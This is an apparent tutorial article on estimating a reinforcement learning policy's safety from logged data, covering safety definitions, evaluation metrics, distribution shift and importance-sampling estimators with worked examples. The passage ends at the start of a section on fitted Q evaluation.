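# Estimating a reinforcement learning policy's safety from logged trajectories

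## What a safe policy is, and what a log can say about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. Trial and error is a problem in medicine, driving and robotics, because an untested policy can hurt someone before anyone learns that it is bad.

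Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform before deployment, using records that another policy has already produced, such as a hospital's past treatment decisions or a fleet's driving logs. Importance sampling reweights the recorded episodes, fitted Q evaluation uses regression to learn the expected future cost, and a third approach treats the recorded decisions as a classification problem. The usefulness of each estimate depends on what the evaluator means by "safe" and on how much of the new policy's behaviour the records contain.

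### States, actions, policies and costs

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ and the policy π takes an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The environment then pays a reward rₜ and moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the program got there. An episode runs for up to T steps, and its record τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) is a trajectory. If d₀ is the distribution of starting states, then the probability of a trajectory is a product, which Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give in this form:

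Pr(τ | π) = d₀(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Much of off-policy evaluation relies on the fact that changing the policy changes only the π factors in this product. The starting-state and transition probabilities stay the same, even if they are unknown.

The target policy, π, is the policy whose safety the evaluator wants to estimate, and nobody has run it. The behaviour policy, π_b, produced the log, which is a fixed set of recorded trajectories. This policy may be an old controller, a group of human operators or a mixture of several sources, and the evaluator may not know its action probabilities.

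The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. J(π) is the expected return under π. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A learned Q-function can also serve as a policy if the program takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

To represent safety, each step has a cost cₜ, separate from the reward, that measures harm. The episode's cost C(τ) is the sum of the cₜ, and a cost Q-function is defined like Q, with cost in place of reward. A Markov decision process with such a cost and a limit on it is called a constrained Markov decision process, a formalism that goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In training, the goal is to maximise expected return among the policies that stay within the limit. An evaluator only has to check whether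 one given policy stays within it.

### Four things that "safe" can mean

Under the most common definition, a policy π is safe if E_π[C(τ)] ≤ κ, where κ is the limit on expected cost. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute its popularity to convenience, because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward and the tools built for one work on the other. They also observe that most work on learning safe policies from fixed data uses this definition.

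A second definition requires that the probability of a violation be at most δ, written P_π(violation) ≤ δ. A violation is an episode in which a forbidden event occurs or the cost exceeds its limit. A policy can meet either definition and fail the other. A delivery robot might be subject to both kinds of limit, with an expected cost below 1 per episode and a collision with a person in at most one episode in 1,000.

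- Policy A scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 0.9, and never hits anybody. It passes both tests.
- Policy B completes 998 episodes in 1,000 at no cost at all, and in the other two hits someone, at a cost of 400. Its expected cost is 0.8, which is better than A's, but it collides twice as often as the rule allows.
- Policy C hits someone in one episode in 2,000, at a cost of 10,000. Its collision rate is within the rule, but its expected cost is 5.

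An evaluator who looked only at the averages would prefer B to A. *SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software library for off-policy evaluation, raises the same objection to averages using the example of self-driving cars, where a catastrophic accident matters even at a probability below 0.1%. The library therefore also estimates the whole distribution of returns and summaries of its bad tail, such as the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few per cent of episodes. The average cost over the worst 1% of episodes is 0.9 for policy A and 80 for policy B.

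That the two definitions are not equivalent is a point that Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also make, but there is a bridge in one direction. Let the cost be 1 at every step spent in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality), so

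P_π(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ Σₜ P_π(sₜ is unsafe) = E_π[number of unsafe steps].

Wachi and colleagues use this to show that a limit of δ on the expected number of unsafe steps guarantees a violation probability of at most δ. The limit can be very conservative. Suppose a policy enters an unsafe zone in one episode in 2,000 and then stays there for 20 steps. Its violation probability is 0.0005, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.01. If δ is 0.001, the policy exceeds the limit tenfold even though its violation probability is half of δ.

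The bridge also needs an undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.9, an unsafe step that comes after 50 others counts for only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a policy that is certain to cause harm at that point could still satisfy a discounted limit of 0.01. Averaging over time also hides violations. If a policy is in an unsafe state for exactly one step of every hundred-step episode, 99% of its steps are safe, but every episode contains a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relaxes a requirement on whole episodes to one on the average step, and notes that the relaxed condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

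Some authors set a stricter requirement for individual decisions: the policy must take no catastrophic action. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) consider tasks that end in either success or failure. They call a state-action pair feasible if an optimal policy would still have some chance of success after it, and catastrophic if even an optimal policy would have none. These labels depend on the task and not on the policy under evaluation, so they can be reused for other policies. However, a feasible action may leave little chance of success. For example, turning onto an icy road is feasible even if the best possible driver would emerge unhurt only one time in a hundred. A policy can therefore avoid every catastrophic pair and still fail often because of unlucky transitions.

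The label also concerns success at the task, so it measures safety only where "success" includes not hurting anyone. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call a state "feasible" if some policy starting there can satisfy the constraint at every future step, a property more directly related to safety. They object to limits on expected cost because such limits bound the total harm across trajectories without addressing violations at individual states.

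The remaining definition compares the new policy with the old. An operator who already has a policy in place may ask only for high confidence that the replacement is no worse, J(π) ≥ J(π_b). High confidence means that the evaluation procedure should accept a worse policy on at most a small share α of the logs that the behaviour policy might have produced. Here α is a share of logs, whereas the δ above is a share of episodes. SCOPE-RL includes several methods for computing such high-confidence bounds, and one of its measures of an estimator's usefulness takes J(π_b) as the risk-free baseline.

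This is a weak standard of safety. If the current policy injures someone in 5% of episodes, a replacement that injures someone in 4% can pass. Because return measures only reward, a faster but more dangerous policy can also pass if the reward doesn't penalize the danger.

The first two definitions can be estimated in similar ways because a probability is also an expectation. Mestres and colleagues write both as limits on the expected value of a function of the whole trajectory. For a violation, that function is 1 if the violation occurs and 0 if it does not. An evaluator can substitute this 0 or 1 for the episode's cost and use much the same methods. The difference is in how rare the informative episodes are.

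### A number, a ranking or a verdict

An evaluator may want only the estimate itself, or may use it to choose among candidate policies or to decide whether to run a policy at all. An estimator can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another.

When the numerical value of the estimate matters, the standard measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of (estimate − true value)² over the policies tested and the logs that could have been collected. For a single policy, it equals the squared bias plus the variance. The bias is the average error across logs, and the variance measures how much the estimates differ from one log to the next.

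When the task is to choose among policies, only their order matters. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the estimates reproduce that order. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the policies' ranks by estimated value and their ranks by true value, as *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no linear relation between the ranks, and −1 means the reverse order. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study aimed at healthcare, deliberately omits mean squared error because its estimates only have to correlate with true performance. Irpan and colleagues had a stronger reason to omit it, because their classifier scores are not estimates of return.

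Accepting or rejecting a policy requires a threshold. The error that matters most is a false pass, where the offline test accepts an unsafe policy. The false-pass rate is the share of unsafe policies that the test accepts. A test that rejects every policy has no false passes, so an evaluation also needs the share of safe policies that the test rejects.

The table shows how much these measures can differ. The second column gives the true violation rates of five policies. The limit is 2.5%, so policies 3, 4 and 5 are unsafe. The figures are invented for illustration.

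| Policy | True rate | Estimator X | Estimator Y | Estimator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean squared error (squared percentage points) | | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| False passes | | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Estimator X halves every rate, so it ranks the policies perfectly even though its estimates are badly wrong. Estimator Z is nearly exact, but its one small error puts an unsafe policy on the safe side of the limit. Only Y, the worst of the three at ranking, passes no unsafe policies. A high rank correlation is also weak evidence of safety because, if every candidate is unsafe, the best-ranked one is too.

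In ordinary commercial use, a live test can still catch a false pass. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) advises against choosing a production policy from offline estimates alone, and describes a two-stage routine in which the estimates produce a shortlist and live A/B tests settle the choice. That is sensible for a recommender system, but a policy that can injure people could do so during the live test, so more of the safety assessment has to happen offline. SCOPE-RL offers a relevant measure, the probability that the shortlisted policies violate a safety requirement once they go live.

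All of these measures require the true value of each policy, which researchers normally get by running the policy. Evidence about how well the estimators work therefore comes mostly from simulators and from tasks where failure does little harm.

### Why a clean log is weak evidence

Suppose a log contains 50,000 drives through a school crossing without an accident. The drivers always slowed to 20 km/h, but the target policy would drive through at 40 km/h. The log measures the behaviour policy, which is how those drivers drove, and contains no information about what happens at 40 km/h.

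This gap is called distribution shift, and Prudencio and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In the first, the target policy takes different actions from those in the log in the same states, as at the crossing. In the second, those actions lead to different states, perhaps ones that never appear in the log. A learned policy tends to make larger mistakes there, which take it even further from the states in the log. Ordinary reinforcement learning can correct such errors by collecting new experience, but an evaluator with a fixed log cannot.

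Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that the target policy would produce. At a minimum, the behaviour policy must have had some chance of producing every state-action pair that the target policy can produce. If it had no chance of producing a pair, reweighting the data will not help, and any estimate rests on assumptions about how similar situations behave. Even when the chance is above zero, a finite log may miss the pair. If the behaviour policy takes a certain action in one of every thousand episodes on average, a log of 125 episodes has about an 88% chance of not containing it.

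A log can also lack violations because someone intervened to prevent them. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe robot data collection in which an outside intervention stops the robot whenever it comes close to an obstacle. The last recorded state then counts as safe because no collision has occurred, even though the robot's inertia would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. They call such states safe-yet-infeasible, and report that existing methods often treat all the data as equally safe when a log has few or no violations. If interventions prevent every collision, the log contains no collision costs, and an estimator that uses the recorded costs directly can estimate zero cost for a policy that drives into walls.

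A log can also lead us to underestimate a target policy's safety if a poor behaviour policy caused many accidents that the target policy would have avoided.

### A three-step task

A small example of this second kind can be checked by hand. A task has T = 3 steps. At each step one action is right and leads on to the next step, and the other ends the episode in failure. Three right actions in a row make a success. The behaviour policy picks the right action 80% of the time and the target policy 95% of the time, independently at each step. The log has 125 episodes:

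| Step | Visits | Right actions | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 64 | 16 |

So 64 of the 125 episodes succeed and 61 fail. This exactly matches the behaviour policy's true success rate of 0.8³ = 51.2%. A real log would match exactly only by luck. Another 125 episodes from the same policy would typically have between 58 and 70 successes. The target policy's true success rate is 0.95³ = 85.7%, which the evaluator doesn't know and wants to estimate.

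Suppose a wrong action has a cost of 1 and a right action has a cost of 0. An episode's cost is then 0 or 1, and its expected cost equals the violation probability, which is 48.8% for the behaviour policy and 14.3% for the target policy. With a limit of 20%, the target policy is safe, although we would have rejected it if we had judged it by the log's failure rate. With a limit of 10%, neither policy is safe. Under either limit, the target policy meets the comparative definition because it is safer than the behaviour policy. It does not meet the strict rule against catastrophic actions, because every wrong action here is catastrophic in Irpan and colleagues' sense and the target policy has a 5% chance of taking one at each step it reaches.

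The distribution shift is mild. The behaviour policy reaches the third step in 64% of episodes, and the target would reach it in 90.25% (0.95²), so the log under-represents the late part of the task. Coverage is good because both actions occur at every step, and even the rarest combination, a wrong action at step 3, appears 16 times. If the target policy could take a third action that the behaviour policy never took, these 305 recorded decisions would not show whether that action was right or wrong.

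## Importance sampling: reweighting the logged trajectories

The three-step log contains a higher proportion of failures than the target policy would produce, but an evaluator who knows both policies' action probabilities can correct for this. A success has probability 0.95³ under the target policy and 0.8³ under the behaviour policy, so each logged success gets a weight of (0.95/0.8)³ ≈ 1.675. With 64 successes in 125 episodes, the estimate is 64 × 1.675 / 125 ≈ 85.7%, which matches the target policy's true success rate.

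Importance sampling makes this correction for every trajectory. The technique comes from statistics, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits Precup, Sutton and Singh with first applying it to policy evaluation, in 2000.

### The ordinary estimator

The importance weight of a trajectory is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Written out in full, it is

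w(τ) = [d₀(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …] / [d₀(s₁) × π_b(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π_b(a₂ | s₂) × …]

The starting-state probability and the transition probabilities appear both above and below the line, so they cancel:

w(τ) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / π_b(a_T | s_T)]

The evaluator therefore needs no model of the patient's physiology or of the other drivers. But the cancellation assumes that the world still behaves as it did when the log was made. If a hospital has since changed its equipment, the two sets of transition probabilities differ and the weights are wrong.

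The ordinary estimate of the expected cost is the average of the weighted costs over the n logged episodes:

Ĉ = (1/n) × Σᵢ w(τᵢ) C(τᵢ)

It is unbiased, because averaging over the behaviour policy's trajectories gives

Σ_τ Pr(τ | π_b) × [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b)] × C(τ) = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π) × C(τ) = E_π[C(τ)].

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that this argument does not use the Markov property. The estimator also works when the recorded states leave out part of the situation, as long as the behaviour policy did not use the missing part to choose actions.

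These are the weights in the three-step task:

| Outcome | Episodes | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 64 | 1.675 | 107.2 |
| Failure at step 1 | 25 | 0.250 | 6.3 |
| Failure at step 2 | 20 | 0.297 | 5.9 |
| Failure at step 3 | 16 | 0.353 | 5.6 |
| All | 125 | | 125 |

The failures have a total weight of 17.8, so the estimated violation rate is 17.8/125 = 14.3%, again the true value. The estimated success rate can exceed 100% if the log happens to contain more successes. With 75 successes, it is 75 × 1.675 / 125 = 100.5%, and about 3% of logs of this size would contain at least that many.

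### Per-decision and weighted estimates

A cost at step t cannot depend on actions taken after t. The per-decision estimator therefore multiplies each cost only by the ratios up to its own step:

Ĉ = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₜ cₜ × [product of the ratios for steps 1 to t]

If a robot scrapes a wall at step 2 of a 50-step episode, the ordinary estimator multiplies that cost by 50 ratios and the per-decision estimator multiplies it by two. Both are unbiased. They give the same answer in the three-step task because a wrong action ends the episode, leaving no later ratios. The per-decision estimator also doesn't help when a violation means the total cost exceeded its limit and the evaluator only knows the total at the end.

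The per-decision estimator can have higher variance than the ordinary one, even though it uses fewer ratios. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives two-step tasks where this happens. In one of them, the variance is 0.2304 for the ordinary estimator and 0.2688 for the per-decision one. The cause is the covariance between steps. For example, if a task always gives a reward of +1 at the first step and −1 at the second, the return is always 0, so the ordinary estimate is exactly 0 for every log. The per-decision estimator weights the two rewards differently, so they no longer cancel.

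The weighted, or self-normalised, estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes:

Ĉ = Σᵢ w(τᵢ) C(τᵢ) / Σᵢ w(τᵢ)

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses this version to evaluate treatment policies on intensive-care records. The weighted estimate always lies between the lowest and highest cost in the log, so it can't produce a probability above 100%. Suppose that in the lucky log with 75 successes, 21 of the 50 failures happen at the first step, 16 at the second and 13 at the third. The ordinary estimates of success and failure are then 100.5% and 11.7%, which add up to about 112%. The weighted estimates are 89.6% and 10.4%.

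Normalising the weights biases the estimate. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the cost of that episode, whatever the target policy is. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an estimator with the same normalised weights. With one trajectory it estimates the behaviour policy's performance, and its average moves towards the target policy's performance as the log grows. The estimate eventually converges to the correct value, but until then it is biased towards the behaviour policy, so a target policy that is more dangerous than the behaviour policy will tend to look safer than it is.

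### Fifty steps instead of three

Suppose the task has 50 steps instead of three, with the same action probabilities, and the log has 10,000 episodes. The target policy's true success rate is 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%. The behaviour policy succeeds with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.0014%, so about 87% of such logs contain no successes and give an estimate of 0. Each success has a weight of (0.95/0.8)⁵⁰, or about 5,400, so a log with one success gives an estimate of 54%, and a log with two gives 108%. The ordinary estimator is still unbiased, since its estimates average 7.7% over many logs, but no single log can give an estimate close to 7.7%.

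One episode contributes its weight if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The mean square of that contribution is 0.8ᵀ × (0.95/0.8)²ᵀ = 1.128ᵀ, which is 1.4 at three steps and 415 at fifty. At fifty steps, an evaluator would need about 4.1 million logged episodes to reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to one percentage point, compared with 710 episodes from the target policy itself if it were safe to run.

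*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, the mean square of the trajectory weight is (1 + χ²)ᵀ, where χ² measures the mismatch between the policies at one step and T is the horizon. Any mismatch therefore makes the mean square grow exponentially with the horizon. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove a similar result for a broad class of Markov processes, and also show that the weighted return of a single trajectory almost surely tends to 0 as the horizon grows. Over long horizons, nearly every logged episode contributes almost nothing to the estimate, and the average depends on a few episodes with enormous weights, which the log will probably not contain.

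Researchers call this the curse of horizon. Jiang and Xie illustrate it with a task that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy chooses between the actions at random, and the target policy always takes the same one. A fairly small log is enough to learn what both actions do. But over 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches the target policy throughout, and all the others have weight 0. Importance sampling treats each sequence of actions as a separate branch of a tree, ignoring that all the trajectories pass through the same state. It wastes data in the fifty-step log in the same way. The 10,000 episodes contain about 50,000 decisions, but the estimate of the success rate uses only the episodes that succeed.

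The curse is mild if the two policies are nearly the same. Weights in the fifty-step task stay at or below about 2.7 only if the ratio for a right action is at most 1.02, which means the target policy chooses the right action at most 81.6% of the time. An evaluator could assess a slight adjustment of the old policy this way, but not a policy that is much better or worse.

### Effective sample size

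The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. For the three-step log, it is 85 out of 125. For the fifty-step task, the same formula with true averages in place of the log's sums gives about 22 out of 10,000.

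*Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that the variance of a weighted average is roughly the variance of the quantity being averaged divided by the effective sample size. This approximation assumes that the weights and the quantity are only weakly correlated, which is doubtful in safety evaluation because the actions that cause harm may have the largest weights.

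Some studies of medical records report very small effective sample sizes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 for a language-model treatment policy on 500 held-out trajectories. The largest weight was 333 times the average, so a single trajectory made up two thirds of the total weight. Lee notes that the effective sample size does not measure how much data is available to fitted Q evaluation, which does not use these weights. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 among 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The study cites 10% as a commonly recommended minimum. If a complication affects 1% of patients, 94 equally weighted patients would include about one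 case.

A low effective sample size is good evidence that an estimate is bad, but a high one is only weak evidence that it is good, because the formula includes only the weights that appear in the log. A fifty-step log without a success almost always has an effective sample size well above 22. Adding one success would lower it to about 7.

### A hazard that the log has missed

In the fifty-step task, the usual error is to estimate that the target policy never succeeds, which would at least make an operator cautious. But the estimated success rate can also be too high.

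Suppose each episode is a single decision, and one of the available actions is fatal. The behaviour policy takes it 1% of the time and the target policy 50% of the time. The probability that a log of 50 episodes doesn't contain the fatal action is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. In that case every logged cost is 0, so the ordinary and weighted estimates of the violation rate are both 0, although the true rate is 50%.

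The table shows the estimates by the number of fatal actions in the log. A fatal action has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and a safe one has a weight of 0.5/0.99 = 0.505.

| Fatal actions in the log | Probability | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0.505 |
| 1 | 31% | 100% | 67% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 8% | 200% | 80% | 2.48 |

The ordinary estimates average 50% over all logs, which is the correct value. The weighted estimates average about 28% because they are biased towards the behaviour policy. Neither average helps an evaluator who has only one log with no deaths in it.

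The effective sample size doesn't help either, because all 50 weights are equal, which makes it 50 out of 50. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets an effective sample size of 500 out of 10,000 as meaning that 95% of the data is irrelevant to the target policy. By that interpretation, all the data in this log is relevant. That is true, but the effective sample size doesn't show that the log is missing the data that matters.

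The weights should average 1 across logs, because the target policy's trajectory probabilities sum to 1. Here they average 0.505, which indicates that about half of what the target policy would do is missing from the log. The weighted estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so its result doesn't show this shortfall. An evaluator who uses it should report the mean weight separately.

This check works well here because the missing share is so large. If the target policy took the fatal action 1% of the time and the behaviour policy 0.01% of the time, a log of 1,000 episodes would have a 90% chance of not containing the action, in which case the mean weight would be 0.990. With several decisions per episode, chance variation would easily hide a shortfall of 0.01. Even in the three-step task, the mean weight has a standard deviation of 0.06 across logs. The check can therefore detect a policy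 that is often fatal, but not one that is fatal in 1% of episodes.

The weights can also average close to 1 overall when the estimate leaves out one group of cases. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, point out that the weights should average 1 for each starting state separately. They describe how a learning algorithm that searches for the policy with the best importance-sampling estimate can choose one that violates this condition. Suppose some patients arrive much sicker than others, and most of their logged treatments end badly. If the policy chooses treatments for them that the log doesn't contain, all those bad outcomes get weight 0, and the estimate describes only the healthier patients. In the paper's worked example, the best possible policy has a true value of 0, but a policy that avoids the logged actions in this way gets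 an estimate of 1. Checking the policy on held-out data is generally not enough, because the estimate can leave out the same group there too. An evaluator should therefore be more suspicious of a target policy trained on the same kind of log.

Importance sampling works very well when the behaviour policy takes the dangerous action more often than the target policy does. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the fatal action 50% of the time and the target policy takes it 1% of the time. Each death then has a weight of 0.02, and 50 logged episodes give as precise an estimate as about 5,000 episodes of the target policy. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) notes that importance sampling was originally intended to make rare, extreme outcomes frequent enough to measure, and proposes searching for a behaviour policy that does this. That is attractive in a simulator,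 but doing it with real patients would mean harming them to get the estimate.

### Probabilities, support and continuous actions

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows π_b exactly. This is realistic if the behaviour policy was a program that recorded its own probabilities, but not if it was a team of doctors. When π_b is unknown, the evaluator can estimate it from the log and use the estimate in the weights.

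Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the behavior policy's probabilities from the same log often gives a lower mean squared error than using the true ones. For example, in the three-step task's lucky log with 75 successes, we can replace 0.8 at each step with the share of right actions in the log at that step. The product of the three shares is the log's success rate, 75/125. The weight divides by this same product, so the two cancel, which removes the effect of the luck and leaves exactly 0.95³, or about 85.7%. But a log of the fifty-step task with no successes would still give an estimate of 0.

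On the other hand, *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that a systematic error, such as a constant relative error in the estimated probabilities, can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the evaluator estimates that the behaviour policy takes the right action 78% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, the average estimated success rate rises from 85.7% to 92.5% in the three-step task and from 7.7% to 27% in the fifty-step task.

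Unrecorded information causes a related problem. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look unwell in ways the record omits, the drug will appear alongside many deaths it did not cause. The weights correct for how often doctors chose the drug in each recorded state, but not for the unrecorded signs of illness that led them to choose it.

Thomas and Brunskill note that the coverage requirement typically rules out deterministic behaviour policies. If a controller always brakes at a junction, its logs contain no evidence of what happens when it doesn't. Operators of recommender systems often add a small amount of random choice so that their logs will be useful later, as Jiang and Xie mention, but few people would want a braking system to do the same. The target policy can be deterministic if the behaviour policy is random enough. However, any trajectory that differs from the target policy's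 choices even once gets a weight of 0, so long episodes leave very little usable data.

Thin overlap between the policies and a complete lack of coverage can look the same in the output. Chen and colleagues point out that the value is still identifiable with thin overlap, and more data will eventually help, but without coverage a log can give at most a range of possible values.

For continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a drug dose, the weights use probability densities. Random policies can have well-behaved ratios, but the differences between the policies still compound over steps. If two controllers add the same amount of Gaussian noise and their average actions differ by one standard deviation, the mean square of the ratio is about 2.7 for one step and 22,000 for the product over ten steps. A deterministic target policy chooses one exact number, which will almost certainly never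 occur in the log. A common workaround counts nearby actions as matches. Accepting a wider range of actions provides more data but adds bias, which could be serious if braking slightly less hard would cause a collision.

### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy for large weights is to clip them, so that any weight above a limit M counts as M. In the fifty-step task with M = 100, one success changes the estimate by 1 percentage point instead of 54, but the estimates average 0.14% when the true value is 7.7%. In the missing-hazard example, M = 10 reduces the average ordinary estimate of the violation rate from 50% to 10%. Clipping lowers the weight of actions that the target policy takes much more often than the behaviour policy did, so if those actions are dangerous, the target policy looks safer than it is.

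Clipping may also fail to make the estimate reliable. Lee capped the one-step ratios at 20, which affected 47% of them, but the effective sample size was still only 1.9. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 256-step sequences, which made the full product impractical, so it weighted each step by its own ratio, clipped to between 0.1 and 10. This keeps the variance down, but a one-step ratio cannot account for how different earlier choices would have changed the situation at that step. That may be acceptable for choosing chess puzzles, but a self-driving car may be in danger because of an earlier choice.

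Omitting decisions that matter little also shortens the product. In *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, Bossens and Thomas (2024) set the ratio to 1 in states where the action has little or no effect on the return. They tested this in a corridor where, after the first move, states that act like a moving walkway carry the program to one end or the other whatever it does. In the longest corridor, dropping the walkway states reduced the mean squared error of ordinary importance sampling from 0.3026 to 0.0031. In a taxi simulation with a long horizon, where most decisions matter, the error of the weighted estimator fell only from 8,234 to 7,949. The method would not help in the fifty-step task, because every decision there can end the episode.

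The method needs a way to identify the irrelevant states. Bossens and Thomas recommend estimating Q-values from the log and dropping a state if the values of all its actions are within a tolerance ε of each other. The bias then depends on ε and on the errors in the Q-values. Dropping states this way is risky when harm is rare. If the log never shows the fatal action in some state, a learned model could give that action an ordinary value, and the procedure would drop the state even though the choice of action there is critical to safety.

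A third approach replaces the product with a single ratio for each state-action pair, which is how often the target policy would reach that pair divided by how often the behaviour policy did. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, showed how to estimate such ratios for long-run state distributions using only the behaviour policy's trajectories. In Jiang and Xie's task with one state and two actions, the ratio never exceeds 2, however long the episode. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that if the ratios are bounded and the evaluator knows them, the variance can grow with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. They also found a two-step task in which even exact ratios increase the variance, from 0.2304 to 0.32.

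The gain comes from different trajectories passing through the same states. In the fifty-step task, the only route to step 40 is 39 right actions in a row, so the state ratio there equals the product of the action ratios. State ratios are also unknown in practice, and errors in learning them bias the estimate. Bossens and Thomas found that in the taxi task at an effective horizon of 1,000, long-run state ratios had a mean squared error of 232, compared with 8,234 for weighted importance sampling. In the shortest corridor, their error was 533, compared with 0.0067 for the ordinary estimator, because episodes there end quickly and there is no stable long-run distribution to estimate.

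Whether weights on individual states are enough depends on the definition of safety. They can estimate the expected cost, which is a sum over steps. They cannot by themselves give the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds its limit, because they do not reconstruct whole episodes. Doubly robust estimators instead combine importance weights with a learned Q-function.

The weights can also come from a classifier, as in B-OPE, the method Sondhi, Arbour and Dimmery (2020) present in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces*. They pair each logged state with its logged action, labeled 0, and with an action the target policy would take, labeled 1, then train a classifier to tell the two pairs apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to label 1, the importance weight is p/(1 − p). In the missing-hazard example, a perfect classifier would give the fatal action p =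 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98, and 0.98/0.02 is about 50, the correct weight.

This avoids estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities, which is especially useful when actions are continuous or the behaviour policy is pieced together from hand-written rules. Sondhi and colleagues prove that the classifier's error limits the bias and variance of the estimate, so an evaluator can tune it like any other classifier. In their tests with continuous actions, the method was more accurate than standard importance weights on every dataset, with less than a third of the error on two of them. With discrete actions, it usually had slightly higher bias but lower overall error.

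B-OPE's classifier predicts which policy chose an action, not whether the action is safe. A fatal action and a harmless one therefore get the same weight if the target policy favours them equally relative to the behaviour policy. Irpan and colleagues instead use a classifier to score whether success is still possible after an action. Like other importance weights, B-OPE's can't account for the harm from a fatal action that is missing from the log. The classifier can learn that the target policy takes this action and the behaviour policy doesn't, but there is no logged outcome to multiply by the weight.

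Sondhi and colleagues tested only single decisions and left sequences to future work. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking coverage in a sequence by training a separate classifier for each step to distinguish logged state-action pairs from pairs that the target policy produces in a learned model of the environment. If the classifier can easily tell them apart, the log covers that step poorly, although an inaccurate model can make the coverage look better or worse than it is.

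## Fitted Q evaluation: learning the expected future cost

Nearly all the decisions that importance sampling wastes in the fifty-step log show either that a right action leads to the next step or that a wrong action ends the episode in failure. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) splits the log into single transitions, learns from them what each action leads to, and chains the results together to estimate the target policy's expected cost over an episode. It uses no importance weights, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

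### The algorithm

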